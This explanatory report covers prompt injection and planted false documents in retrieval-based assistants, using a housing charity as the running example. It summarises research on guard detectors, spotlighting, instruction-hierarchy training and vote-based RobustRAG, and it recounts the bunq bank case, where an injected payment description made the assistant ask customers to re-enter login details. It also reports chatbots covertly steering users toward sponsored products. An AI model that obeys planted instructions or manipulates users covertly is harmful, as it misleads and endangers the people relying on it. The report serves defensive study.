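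Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, found a similar problem in three other open models (7 to 12 billion parameters). They took 3,000 questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions and used a language model to add plausible errors to the supporting passages. Each model answered every question 15 times without passages, 15 times with the correct passages and 15 times with the altered ones. With the altered passages, the models answered many questions wrong almost every time.

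The researchers also looked separately at questions that a model had mostly answered correctly without any passages but mostly got wrong with the altered ones. The model's measured uncertainty stayed low on these questions. In one demonstration, Zhou and colleagues gave a model the false statement that "Oliver Trump" had won the US presidential election. The model repeated the invented name, and its internal scores for that answer were higher than those for the name it had given without the statement.

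These results seem to conflict with Fasolino's experiment, in which a model declined more often to commit to an answer as more of its passages became false, but the tests differed in important ways. Fasolino's small edits could leave a passage awkward or irrelevant to the question, whereas Ren and colleagues used passages written to lead to one particular answer. Fasolino also counted cautious wording, while the other two teams measured probabilities inside the model. Clumsy edits may make a model hesitate, but operators can't rely on that hesitation for protection because a careful attacker may not make such edits.

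The evidence comes from fairly small models and doesn't show how the largest current ones behave, but it does show that confidence can't serve as a general test for planted text. Ren and colleagues had more success with a detector that examines how the model divides its attention between passages, but this requires access to the model's internals, which operators on hosted platforms usually lack.

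### What these checks do catch

Grounding checks are still worth running, because language models make things up even when no one is attacking the system. Es and colleagues tested their faithfulness score on questions about 50 Wikipedia pages. For each question, human judges chose the more faithful of two answers, one written with the page and one without it. The score matched the judges' choice 95% of the time. When the researchers instead asked a language model to rate each answer from 0 to 10, the ratings matched 72% of the time.

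This test was fairly easy because one answer in each pair came from a model that had not seen the page. But it resembles a common failure, in which the assistant ignores the passages and answers from memory. If the charity's corpus contains a helpline's correct phone number and the model invents another, a grounding check has a good chance of catching the error.

The checks can also expose some prompt injections, particularly those that take the assistant away from its task. OWASP recommends measuring context relevance, groundedness and answer relevance as one of several ways to reduce the harm from prompt injection. The most common injection on the open web is an instruction to return random numbers. If the assistant obeyed it, the answer would have no support in the passages and no connection to the tenant's question, so its groundedness and answer relevance scores should both be low.

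An instruction to give a particular wrong answer is harder to catch because the instruction itself may contain that answer. If an attacker plants an email telling the assistant to give tenants a wrong phone number, the number appears in the retrieved text, and a grounding check may count it as supported.

A refusal should get a low answer relevance score because it doesn't address the question, so the charity could use that score to list the questions its assistant declines. But the score doesn't show why the assistant refused, so someone would still have to read the retrieved passages behind each refusal.

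### Comparing answers with an independent source

An operator can keep the faithfulness formula but compare the answer with a different source. In the benefits example, suppose the software checks the four statements against a separate copy of the official guidance instead of the retrieved passages. The guidance gives the limit as one month. If it also supports the other three statements, the answer that repeats the planted page now scores 3/4, and the answer with the true deadline scores 4/4.

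This works only if the attacker can't write to the second source. A copy of the guidance that the charity downloads directly from the government would qualify. Another document from the same corpus might not, because an attacker who can plant one email can plant several that agree with each other. The charity also has to keep the copy up to date, or the check will reject new rules and approve old ones.

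The other limit is how much the trusted source covers. If the charity blocked every statement that the official guidance doesn't support, its assistant could say very little about local matters. The software therefore has to distinguish statements that the trusted source contradicts from those it doesn't cover. NLI models are supposed to do this, but the one that Giri and colleagues used often mistook unrelated text for a contradiction. A charity that relied on such a model would block many correct answers about local services.

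It may be more practical to check only the details that would do the most harm if wrong. The office manager could keep a short list of national deadlines, benefit rates and official phone numbers, each copied from the organisation responsible for it. Ordinary software could then hold back any answer whose dates, amounts or phone numbers differed from the list. This would catch the three-month deadline, which the entailment check, the citation and the model's confidence would all have supported.

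Grounding and accuracy checks would not catch a false closing date for a hardship fund if a planted email were the charity's only source for the date. Someone would have to ask the council, using contact details that did not come from the email.

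## What can users and operators without security training notice?

A manipulated answer usually looks like any other answer. It comes from an assistant the user already trusts, in its normal tone and often with a source attached. In experiments, most people did not notice when an assistant was steering them, and warnings changed their behaviour only in some situations.

### A request from the bank's own assistant

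In April 2026, the security company Blue41 described a flaw it had found in the AI assistant of bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) explains that a €0.02 transfer from a stranger could carry a prompt injection in its description field. When the customer who received the transfer later asked to see her recent transactions, the assistant retrieved that payment along with the others and followed the injected instructions.

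The customer would have seen what looked like a request from the bank to confirm her identity again. It would have appeared in the bank's own app, in reply to her question, and could have mentioned her real transactions.

The usual advice from banks and police doesn't help here. The customer can't check the sender's address because the message has none. People are also told to distrust unexpected messages and to open the official app instead of following a link, but she started the conversation and is already in the app. The payment stays in her transaction list, but few people would connect two cents from a stranger with a request from their bank. A rule about the action would work better, such as never entering login details because a chat asks for them.

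This account comes from Blue41, which sells monitoring for AI assistants. Blue41 describes a controlled demonstration, names no victim, and says that it and bunq confirmed that the fix worked. The assistant already had safeguards, but they did not stop the attack.

Five weeks earlier, bunq's *Irish users trust bank-built AI nearly twice as much as generic chatbots* (2026) had used that survey result to promote the bank's assistant. The survey is marketing, but if it is even roughly right, people are more likely to believe a false message from a bank's assistant than from a generic chatbot. In the same way, they would be more likely to trust a fraudster's phone number if the housing charity's assistant gave it to them.

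### How often people open the sources

Google's AI Overviews, AI-written summaries with source links, shown above the ordinary search results, give some idea of how people treat cited sources. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18% of their searches produced an overview, and people clicked on one of its sources in about 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% when there was no overview.

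The researchers could match clicks only to the first three sources in each overview, and many searches are too trivial to check. But people seldom open sources even when their task is to judge accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine assistants. For every assistant, the students clicked on or hovered over the references less than 25% of the time. They mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5, even with assistants whose references were poor.

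*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) describes a larger test, in which 199 people each answered six multiple-choice questions with the help of a chatbot that was wrong on three of them. Participants could also look anywhere else they liked, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened. Eighty-two people checked a source other than an AI tool on all six questions, and 63 never did. Trust in chatbots strongly predicted who checked, but whether the chatbot's answer was wrong made no measurable difference.

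The chatbot always gave links, but participants reached only 1% of the non-AI pages they visited through them. People who checked mostly searched for themselves. This is the better habit against a planted document, because the assistant's link may lead back to the planted page. However, people who visited more non-AI pages were no more accurate, probably in large part because Yazan and colleagues had deliberately chosen questions with confusing search results. A tenant looking for the closing date of a local hardship fund could have a similar problem if the council's page is out of date or hard to find.

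### How well people judge a wrong answer

A user who doesn't open the sources may still recognise bad advice. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 chatbot answers about common health problems, five of them inaccurate. This is how participants judged those five:

| Subject of the inaccurate answer | Judged it accurate | Neutral | Judged it inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
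| Headache with visual disturbance | 35.7% | 22.6% | 41.7% |
| Chest pain | 27.0% | 31.3% | 41.7% |
| Rash | 21.7% | 20.0% | 58.3% |
| Child with high fever | 17.4% | 11.3% | 71.3% |
| Heartburn | 11.3% | 12.2% | 76.5% |

Overall, participants rejected the inaccurate advice 58% of the time and accepted it 23% of the time. They did much better than chance, but an operator could not rely on them to catch errors. The wording of the advice probably affected how they judged it. The heartburn answer told the user to ignore the problem because heartburn is "never dangerous", which many people know to be false. The headache answer attributed the pain to eye strain or dehydration and suggested rest and water, and more than a third of participants thought it was accurate.

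The researchers judged the answers' accuracy themselves, without a clinician, and showed everyone the scenarios in the same order. The study also covers a subject that most adults know something about. A tenant has no comparable knowledge of a fund's closing date, so a wrong date sounds as plausible as the right one.

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) found no significant difference between participants' trust in low-accuracy AI answers (average score 4.06) and in doctors' answers (3.85). In law, *Objection Overruled!* (2024) found that lay people were more willing to act on advice from ChatGPT than on advice from UK lawyers in traffic, planning and property cases. The experiment measured willingness to act, so it doesn't show whether people would spot a legal error.

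A 2025 study in JAMA Network Open tested prompt injection in medical advice from commercial models. According to Scimex's *AI chatbot health advice is vulnerable to deliberately malicious prompts*, the models gave bad advice in 94.4% of moderate- or high-risk cases. They also did so in 91.7% of extremely high-risk cases, such as recommending thalidomide, which can cause severe birth defects, to pregnant women. The study was a simulation without patients, and some patients would presumably have questioned the advice.

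### People who met a steered assistant

No published study appears to have measured how often lay users notice that a planted document has changed a RAG system's answer. *FlippedRAG* (2025) reports a related experiment in which 54 people's opinions on three controversial topics differed significantly depending on whether they had read manipulated or normal answers from a RAG system. The result does not show whether participants noticed the manipulation.

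The best evidence on what users notice comes from assistants that follow hidden instructions from their operator. These instructions don't come from an attacker, but the user is in much the same position because she doesn't know about them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular readers of e-books choose a book to receive. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the catalogue as "sponsored". Of the people who used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4% chose one. Of those who used a chatbot instructed to promote sponsored books, 61.2% chose one, and only 22.3% reported noticing any bias.

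When the chatbot also had instructions to hide what it was doing, the share of people choosing a sponsored book fell to 40.7%, and the share noticing any bias fell to 14.6%. Concealment reduced the chatbot's influence, but it still had far more than the search page. An attacker who wants to change one answer for many tenants might accept less influence in return for a lower chance of being noticed. Attacks on AI agents can also combine harm with concealment. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition that counted only attacks achieving both, and all 13 models were vulnerable.

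*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) gave 150 people two tasks, planning a trip and researching a work presentation, with an assistant that sometimes used manipulative tactics such as flattery or favouring a brand. Participants could flag anything suspicious. Across all groups, including those that received help, 80% of participants flagged none of the manipulative replies.

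People may need to find out whether an assistant's answers were correct before they learn to distrust it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss difficult reasoning questions with an assistant over five conversations. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that was always right did no better, at 38%.

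A benefits assistant gives users almost no immediate feedback when an answer is wrong. A tenant given a false deadline finds out weeks later, if at all, and a farmer given false advice may find out only at harvest. By then, the assistant may have given the same answer to many other people.

In another of these experiments, participants followed advice from an AI 83% of the time and advice from another participant 65% of the time. So a stranger's false claim may be more persuasive when the charity's assistant repeats it than it would be in the stranger's own email.

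### What the office manager can see

The charity's office manager has an advantage over any one tenant because she may be able to compare many answers. Blue41 lists changes that can show that someone has manipulated an assistant, such as including links to outside websites, leaving out information it normally displays or using unexpected sources of data. Someone without security training could recognise some of these changes if she could see the records and knew what was normal. A false closing date would cause none of these changes, because the assistant would be answering in its usual style from an inbox it is supposed to search.

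She could instead wait for complaints, but these depend on users noticing that something is wrong. Few people flagged anything in Poonsiriwong and colleagues' experiment, so a "report this answer" button would probably bring in few reports of manipulation. Checking web pages by eye would also miss most web injections, because they are hidden from readers.

Her colleagues who advise tenants every day are better placed to notice a wrong deadline. But in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who said they knew a topic well were less accurate when the chatbot was wrong, and they agreed with it more often. People who knew more about chatbots were more accurate in the same situation. The questions were closer to trivia than to professional work, so the result may not apply to experienced advisers, but it still gives them a reason to look up a date even when it sounds right.

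Beyond this, what the office manager can notice depends on her no-code platform and her contract with its supplier. She would need to establish:

- Whether she can open a past answer and read every passage the model received, including those the answer doesn't cite, such as the email in the EchoLeak attack.
- Which sources and guards are switched on by default, and whether the guards examine retrieved passages or only the tenant's question.
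- Whether the supplier's terms make the supplier or the charity responsible for investigating a manipulated answer, and how long the supplier keeps the records.

She should try the first of these herself by taking an answer that a real tenant got last week and looking for the text it was based on. If she can't find it, she can't tell whether a wrong answer came from a planted document or from an ordinary model error. The contract matters because the supplier and the charity could each reasonably blame the other. The supplier may run the software that failed to stop the email, but the charity chose to connect the inbox.

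### Whether warnings change behaviour

A warning is one of the few protections an operator can add without technical help. The most encouraging result concerns political persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans talked to a model instructed to change their views. Some first read a short notice that such models can have motives beyond accuracy and may present information selectively. The notice reduced the change in their views by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%) and did not significantly reduce their general trust in AI. Telling people which side the model would argue for had no measurable additional effect.

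Salvi and colleagues found much less benefit. When they warned shoppers that the chatbot would promote some books and labelled those books "Sponsored", 55.5% still chose a promoted book, compared with 61.2% without the warning. The difference was not statistically significant.

The two tasks left people with different alternatives. Someone who distrusts a political argument can keep her earlier opinion, but a shopper still has to choose a book, and the sponsored one may suit her. A tenant who needs a closing date is more like the shopper, because she has no earlier belief to return to. If the warning doesn't tell her where else to ask, she may well use the date anyway. Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs.

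There is little evidence that general disclaimers make people more cautious about health advice. In Denecke and Gabarron's study, between 50% and 89% of participants said they would seek a second opinion after answers with a disclaimer, compared with between 41% and 88% after answers without one. These ranges overlap almost completely, though the answers also differed in other ways, so the study does not isolate the effect of the disclaimer.

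Warnings that appear at the moment of manipulation work better. In Poonsiriwong and colleagues' experiment, they reduced the rate at which people followed manipulative recommendations from 71.7% to 53.7%. A version that also made people type a response did not reduce it significantly. The successful warnings did not make people flag more manipulation or report greater awareness of it, so people can resist a suggestion without recognising what is wrong with it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested more detailed warnings on 488 people seeking advice from a model with a harmful hidden aim. An interface named the model's tactics and explained its hidden incentives during the conversation. Its users shifted their beliefs towards the model's aim 78% less than people without it.

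Both systems depend on software that can identify manipulation from behaviour such as flattery or false urgency, but a plain sentence giving the wrong date contains neither. The charity could display a warning on every answer, but Poonsiriwong and colleagues point to earlier research showing that people get used to repeated warnings. Users can also distrust a chatbot too much. When Yazan and colleagues' chatbot was right, participants who thought a question was too hard for it were much more likely to reject its answer.

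A more useful label might describe the source of a particular answer. It could state that the closing date comes from an email that nobody at the charity has checked, and give the council's phone number from a list kept by staff so that the tenant can call to confirm. The software would only need to record where each passage came from, not recognise manipulation. These experiments did not test such a label. The platform would have to add it, because a planted instruction might make the model change the label or leave it out.

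## Can planted text be kept out, detected or ignored?

An operator can keep planted text out of the corpus, use a guard to detect it before the model reads it, or choose a model trained to ignore instructions in documents. Only the first offers much protection against a false statement that contains no instruction.

### Deciding what may enter the corpus

Corpus control does not depend on recognising an attack. If a stranger's email never reaches the index, it makes no difference whether the email contains a command or a false closing date. The drawback is reduced coverage, because the housing charity's assistant can no longer answer from the sources the charity removes.

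Official guidance is the easiest of the charity's four sources to control. The nightly job can download it directly from named sections of the government's website, so an attacker would have to get something published there.

For public web pages, the charity needs a list of approved sources. The list should preferably name individual pages, because the same council site may have a hardship fund page with one author and a noticeboard with hundreds. Someone also has to review the list from time to time, since a small advice group might close and let its web address lapse, and a stranger could then register the address and publish there. The software can hold back any page that has changed substantially until staff have read it, but this won't catch text that was there when the charity approved the page. Many affected pages carry an injection for a year or more.

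Staff can't review text they can't see, so software has to remove hidden text first. Converting a web page to plain text deletes the comments in its code but keeps any words that the page's styling hides from readers. To remove those words, the software has to load the page as a browser would and keep only what appears on screen. This filter would have removed 92% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found still present in the displayed part of a page's code.

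PDFs and emails can contain hidden text too. Software can turn each page into an image and read the words back from it. This discards anything a person couldn't see, but may misread a digit in a date or amount. Software can also delete characters that take up no space on screen. Hindi and Marathi use some of these to control how letters join, so a farming service in Bihar or Maharashtra would need a more selective filter than an English housing charity.

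The only check on staff uploads is currently a quick look by the person uploading them. In a proper review, a second person would confirm that the document came from the organisation named on it and compare its deadlines, amounts and phone numbers with that organisation's website. This is slow, as the farming services studied by Collis and colleagues found when checking their own documents. The charity could limit the work by checking only details that would harm a tenant if wrong, and by giving each document an expiry date.

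The inbox is the hardest source to justify. Email systems can often verify which domain a message came from, but not whether its contents are true, and one of the phishing emails that Barracuda analysed came from a public-sector address. The safest choice is to stop indexing the inbox. When an email announces a new closing date, an adviser can confirm it with the council and add it to a page that staff maintain. The change would reach the assistant a day or two later, and tenants could no longer ask about individual letters, the reason the office manager connected the inbox. If she keeps it connected, she could at least stop the assistant from using one person's email to answer other people's questions.

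The index should record each passage's provenance, meaning where it came from, who added it and when. It can also store a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. Provenance lets the software rank official guidance above an email and lets the office manager find every passage from one sender, but it doesn't guarantee that a passage is true.

### How well guards detect planted text

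A guard can check documents during indexing or passages after retrieval. Google uses guards in its Gemini assistant to filter out emails and files that contain malicious instructions, and it shows users a notice when a defence has been triggered. In one of Google's examples, the notice replaces the summary the user asked for. The charity would usually do better to drop the suspicious passage and answer from the others, because withholding the whole answer would let a planted document cause a refusal even when the guard had caught it.

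Researchers often rate guards with the F1 score, which combines recall (R), the share of planted passages that the guard flags, and precision (P), the share of flagged passages that are planted.

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If a corpus contains 100 planted passages and a guard flags 120 passages, 90 of them planted, the guard's precision is 75%, its recall is 90% and its F1 score is about 82%. A guard that misses nearly all planted passages has an F1 score close to zero, even if it never flags a clean one.

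Yin and colleagues tested three guards that anyone can download on the altered product descriptions from their retrieval and reranking experiment. They also trained their own guard. The table gives F1 scores on equal numbers of altered and clean documents, with a range where a column covers several attacks. The first row shows how often each kind of attack succeeded in the full system with no guard.

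| | Fixed override instruction (one attack) | Refined by a language model (three attacks) | Gradient-based (three attacks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success without a guard | 15% | 40–54% | 1–2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 21% | 11–20% | 21–74% |
| Qwen3Guard | 2% | 1–42% | 1–2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 96% | 0–1% | 1–81% |
| Guard trained by the researchers | 99% | 95–99% | 90–99% |

The downloadable guards performed worst against the most successful attacks. Prompt Guard 2 caught the fixed instruction almost every time, though that attack usually failed anyway, but the guard missed nearly all the attacks that a language model had refined. Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard are general safety models, built mainly to recognise content such as threats or requests for dangerous information, and an altered product description contains nothing of that kind. An operator therefore can't assume that a well-known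 guard is designed to detect planted text.

The researchers' own guard averaged 96.9%. They built it by further training Prompt Guard 2 on altered and clean documents from only 104 shopping queries, and tested it on different queries. The result shows that a small guard can learn to recognise attacks its developers already have examples of. But the same seven attack methods appeared in training and testing, so the test doesn't show whether the guard would recognise a new one. The guard may also do worse on benefits advice than on product listings.

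The average fell to 81.2% when about one document in ten was altered, which is closer to the likely proportion among ten search results. The share of alarms that were false rose from about 3% to 29%. Yin and colleagues attribute this rise to the larger number of clean documents, which explains most of it. With nine clean documents for each altered one and unchanged error rates, about 21% of the alarms would have been false. The guard probably also wrongly flagged a slightly higher share of clean documents in the second test.

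### Why most alarms would be false

In a real corpus, planted passages are likely to be far rarer than one in ten. Suppose one passage in 10,000 is planted, and a guard catches 97% of planted passages and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. In a corpus of a million passages, the guard catches 97 of the 100 planted ones but also flags 9,999 clean ones, so only about 1% of its 10,096 alarms are correct.

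The general formula is

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

where r is the guard's recall, f is the share of clean passages it wrongly flags, and b is the share of all passages that are planted, called the base rate. At the rate Khodayari and colleagues found on the web, one page in 124,000, about one alarm in 1,280 would be correct. For half the alarms to be correct at a base rate of one in 10,000, the guard could wrongly flag only about one clean passage in 10,000.

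If the charity had 10,000 passages, one of them planted, the guard would raise about 100 false alarms. Deleting everything it flagged would remove 1% of the genuine material, which might include the only page about the hardship fund. The office manager could review 100 alarms in an afternoon, but the nightly job keeps adding passages. At 200 a night, she would get about two false alarms a day and a real one about every seven weeks. After a month of nothing but false alarms, she would probably stop reading them carefully.

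Checking passages after retrieval can cause false alarms. If the system retrieves five clean passages per question and the guard's errors are independent, the guard would wrongly flag at least one passage for about 5% of questions.

The guard is still useful, because a passage it doesn't flag has only about a one in 330,000 chance of being planted. Knowing where passages come from also makes its alarms more reliable. Suppose emails and open web pages make up a tenth of the corpus and contain all the planted text. If the guard checks only those sources, the base rate rises to one in 1,000, about 9% of its alarms are correct, and there are a tenth as many false alarms to review.

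### Small detectors that run on local hardware

Some operators don't want to send tenants' questions or private documents to another company for checking. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) describes a guard model with about 0.5 billion parameters, small enough to run on an operator's own computer. It reads the user's question together with the retrieved text, because whether a sentence is an attack can depend on context. A command to delete files is normal in a software manual but suspicious in a news article.

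Rai had one language model write 5,233 example cases and a larger one label them again without seeing the original labels. The two agreed on 95% of the cases, and Rai trained the guard only on cases where they agreed. These are the results on 659 test cases:

| Guard | Attacks caught | Clean cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Rai's small detector | 99.4% | 2.6% |
| ProtectAI's classifier | 88.8% | 7.0% |
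| Prompt Guard (first version) | 90.0% | 69.0% |
| Keyword filter | 68.8% | 12.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1 billion parameters) | 43.7% | 45.9% |

Prompt Guard wrongly flagged more than two-thirds of the clean cases in Rai's test, whereas its second version had no false alarms in Yin and colleagues' test. The tests also used different material. Rai's clean cases include documentation and how-to text full of commands, while Yin and colleagues used product descriptions. Benefits guidance is much more like Rai's material, since it is full of instructions and deadlines. A supplier's false-alarm rate therefore means little to the charity unless the supplier measured it on similar documents.

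Rai also tested 120 pairs of cases in which the same sentence was harmless in one case and an attack in the other. The small detector labelled both cases correctly in 75% of pairs, compared with 54% for the next best guard. On the main test, the detector still caught 98.7% of attacks when Rai hid the user's question from it, so most of the evidence was in the retrieved text. The question mainly helped with ambiguous sentences.

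The test cases came from the same generator as the training cases, so the 99.4% is weak evidence of how well the detector would handle attacks that people write themselves. Rai did not test attackers who adapt to the detector, languages other than English, or legal, medical and financial documents. If one case in 10,000 contained an attack, only about one alarm in 260 would be correct, even if the test rates held in use. The detector takes about 0.3 to 0.4 seconds per question, which is noticeable but probably acceptable in a benefits chatbot.

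The detector failed most clearly on knowledge poisoning. Rai gave it 300 false passages from the PoisonedRAG experiments, none of which contained an instruction, and it flagged two (0.7%). The same model had flagged 14.3% before its training, so training it to detect planted instructions had apparently made it less likely to flag anything else. Rai concludes that an operator worried about false statements needs a separate fact check. Giri and colleagues' index also missed nearly all swapped facts.

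### Marking retrieved text

Software can also label retrieved text so that the model is less likely to treat it as a request. Spotlighting, a method from researchers at Microsoft, changes the appearance of the retrieved text and tells the model what the change means. The software can mark the start and end of each passage, insert a particular character between words, or encode the whole passage so that it no longer resembles ordinary writing. Stronger changes make the model less likely to mistake the passage for the operator's instructions, but a weak model may have trouble understanding an encoded passage.

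Google similarly places text around the content in Gemini, reminding the model to do the user's task and ignore instructions in the content. An operator can add markers and reminders without retraining the model, if the platform allows changes to the prompt.

Ramakrishnan and Balaji (2025), in *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, tested a combination of protections on 847 attack cases and seven models. With no protection, the attacks succeeded 73.2% of the time. A filter on retrieved text lowered this to 41.0%. Adding markers, a stated order of priority and a warning about planted text lowered it to 23.4%, and adding a final check of the model's answer lowered it to 8.7%. The full set of protections wrongly flagged 5.7% of harmless passages and kept 94.3% of the models' normal performance.

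The percentages don't apply to current products, because the models tested included GPT-4 and Llama 2, which date from 2023, and the list of attacks was fixed in advance. The general pattern is still plausible. Marking helped considerably but left many attacks working, much like the attempts to separate instructions from data inside the model.

### Training a model to ignore planted instructions

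Training can make the model more likely to respect the markers. StruQ, short for structured queries, reserves special tokens to mark the operator's instructions and the data. The software deletes those tokens from retrieved text so that an outsider can't imitate them. Developers then train the model on examples in which the data sometimes contains an extra instruction and the correct response always follows only the operator's instruction.

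SecAlign adds preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt. In each pair, y₊ carries out the real instruction and y₋ carries out the planted one. Training reduces the quantity

L = −log σ(β[log(π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)) − log(π(y₋)/π₀(y₋))])

where π(y) is the probability that the model gives to response y, and π₀(y) is the probability it gave before this training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that controls how far the model may move from its earlier behaviour. At the start, the two ratios are 1 and L is about 0.69. It falls as the model makes the good response more likely and the bad one less likely. StruQ shows the model only what it should do, while SecAlign also trains it away from what it should not do.

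An instruction hierarchy extends the idea to every source of text the model may receive. Developers rank the system's or operator's instructions above the user's, and both above text from documents and tools. They train the model to follow the higher-ranking instruction when two conflict. If the charity instructs the model to give only the official helpline number and an email contains an instruction to give another, the model should ignore the instruction in the email.

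All of this training makes a model more likely to ignore planted instructions but does not guarantee that it will. The supplier usually does the training, so the charity benefits only if its no-code platform provides a model trained this way, which may not be the newest one.

### How often current models still obey

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), a safety report published with the model, describes Astra as the company's most robust model so far against prompt injection. OpenAI trained it against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. The table compares Astra with its predecessor.

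| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated indirect attacks: share that succeeded | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan's collected attacks: at least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Improper instructions on a simulated message board: how often the model followed them | 52% | 0% |

This is a large improvement, but the rows measure different things. In the first row, GPT-Red supplied the attacks for both training and testing, so the figure may be low partly because Astra was trained against the same attacker. The second row uses 1,810 attacks from public competitions run by Gray Swan, a security company. Its figures are higher partly because an attacker gets 15 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, 15 attempts would produce at least one success about 3% of the time, still well below 8.5%. The rest of the difference presumably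 comes from the attacks and the tasks.

In the message board test, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol a browsing task and let it find a board with instructions to disclose private information or approve improper access. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behaviour. The model resisted more than 96% of attacks in the first test but followed the planted instructions about half the time in this one, so a single resistance score is a poor guide to how a model will behave in a new setting.

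Direct attacks are now much less of a problem for these models, and Astra resisted 99.99% of them. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported the same pattern for the earlier model, which failed rarely in direct chat but more often when the attack came through tools or outside content. Planted text in a RAG system is an attack of the second kind, which the models resist less well.

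*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card for those two Anthropic models, reports that resistance to indirect injection improved. Anthropic has since released version 5.2, and its system card covers prompt injection under agentic systems, according to the contents list in Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Google trains Gemini on adversarial examples, and Google DeepMind (2025) describes an automated system that constantly attacks the model to find weaknesses. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a test of whether a planted email can make an assistant send the user's private details to an attacker.

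Most of these tests therefore measure whether an AI agent takes a harmful action, such as leaking data or moving money, whereas the charity's assistant only answers questions. An instruction to include a different phone number looks much less dangerous than one to transfer funds, so a model might resist it less often, though the system cards don't establish whether this happens.

Defences with low reported attack success rates have failed against attackers who adapted to them, and The Hacker News (2025) reports that Google found the same for basic protections. Gray Swan's attacks date from the first half of 2026, before Astra's release, so their writers were presumably targeting earlier models. Human attackers can also try far more than 15 times. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts in the competition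 where all 13 models proved vulnerable. A stranger can send the charity as many emails as its spam filter lets through.

### False statements contain nothing to ignore

Suppose a planted email gives the closing date of the council's hardship fund as 28 March instead of 14 March, and contains no request to the assistant. Spotlighting would correctly mark the date as data, and the charity has instructed the model to answer from the data. A model that followed those instructions perfectly would give tenants a deadline two weeks too late.

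Training doesn't help either. StruQ and SecAlign train the model to prefer responses that do the operator's task over ones that do the attacker's. In this case, doing the operator's task produces the response the attacker wants, so the model has no bad response to learn to avoid. An instruction hierarchy doesn't help because only the charity has given an instruction, so there is no conflict to resolve. Even a model that resisted every attack in OpenAI's tests could repeat the date.

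To reject the planted text, the system needs evidence about the fund or the sender. It could compare several passages, for example by choosing the closing date that most of them give, but that requires other passages that mention the date.

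## Can a system be built so that one bad document does little harm?

A system can stop one planted document from deciding an answer if enough of the other retrieved passages contain the correct answer. It can also stop a manipulated model from leaking data or taking harmful actions, though the system will then complete fewer of the tasks people give it. Neither approach corrects an answer whose only source is a planted document.

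### Answering from each passage separately

In an ordinary RAG system, the model reads all the retrieved passages together, so an instruction or false statement in one can affect what the model does with the rest. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a design called RobustRAG, in which the model answers the question once for each passage, without seeing the others, and software combines the answers. One planted passage can then corrupt only one of those answers.

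The simplest way to combine answers is to take a vote. Suppose a tenant asks a housing charity's assistant how long she has to challenge a benefits decision, and the system retrieves ten passages. Eight lead the model to the correct answer, "one month", and two old pages lead it to "three months". If an attacker replaces two passages, at worst two votes move from "one month" to "three months", and the correct answer still wins by 6 votes to 4. Replacing three passages can produce a tie, and replacing four can make "three months" win.

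In general, if the true answer has a votes and its closest rival has b, replacing k passages can take k votes from one and give k to the other. The true answer is certain to win if

a − b > 2k

In the example, a − b is 6, so the answer is safe against two replacements but not three. The attacker's wording makes no difference because each planted passage gets only one vote, however persuasive it is. This guarantee is stronger evidence than a low attack success rate, which covers only the attacks that someone has tried.

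Votes are hard to count when the model writes freely, because "one month" and "you have a month to ask" are the same answer in different words. Xiang and colleagues use two methods for this:

- **Keywords.** Software lists the distinct keywords in each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. It discards the rare keywords and asks the model to answer the question from the rest, without the passages.
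- **Token probabilities.** As the model writes each token, it calculates a separate set of probabilities for each passage, and the software adds them up. A probability can't exceed 1, so one passage can add at most 1 to any token's total.

They tested RobustRAG with ten web pages from Google Search for each question and assumed that an attacker controlled one of them. These are the results for Llama 2, with a range where they tried both methods:

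| Questions | Ordinary RAG, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, guaranteed correct with one bad page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| Short answers (RealtimeQA) | 61% | 61–64% | 31–34% |
| Short answers (Natural Questions) | 57% | 53–56% | 31–36% |

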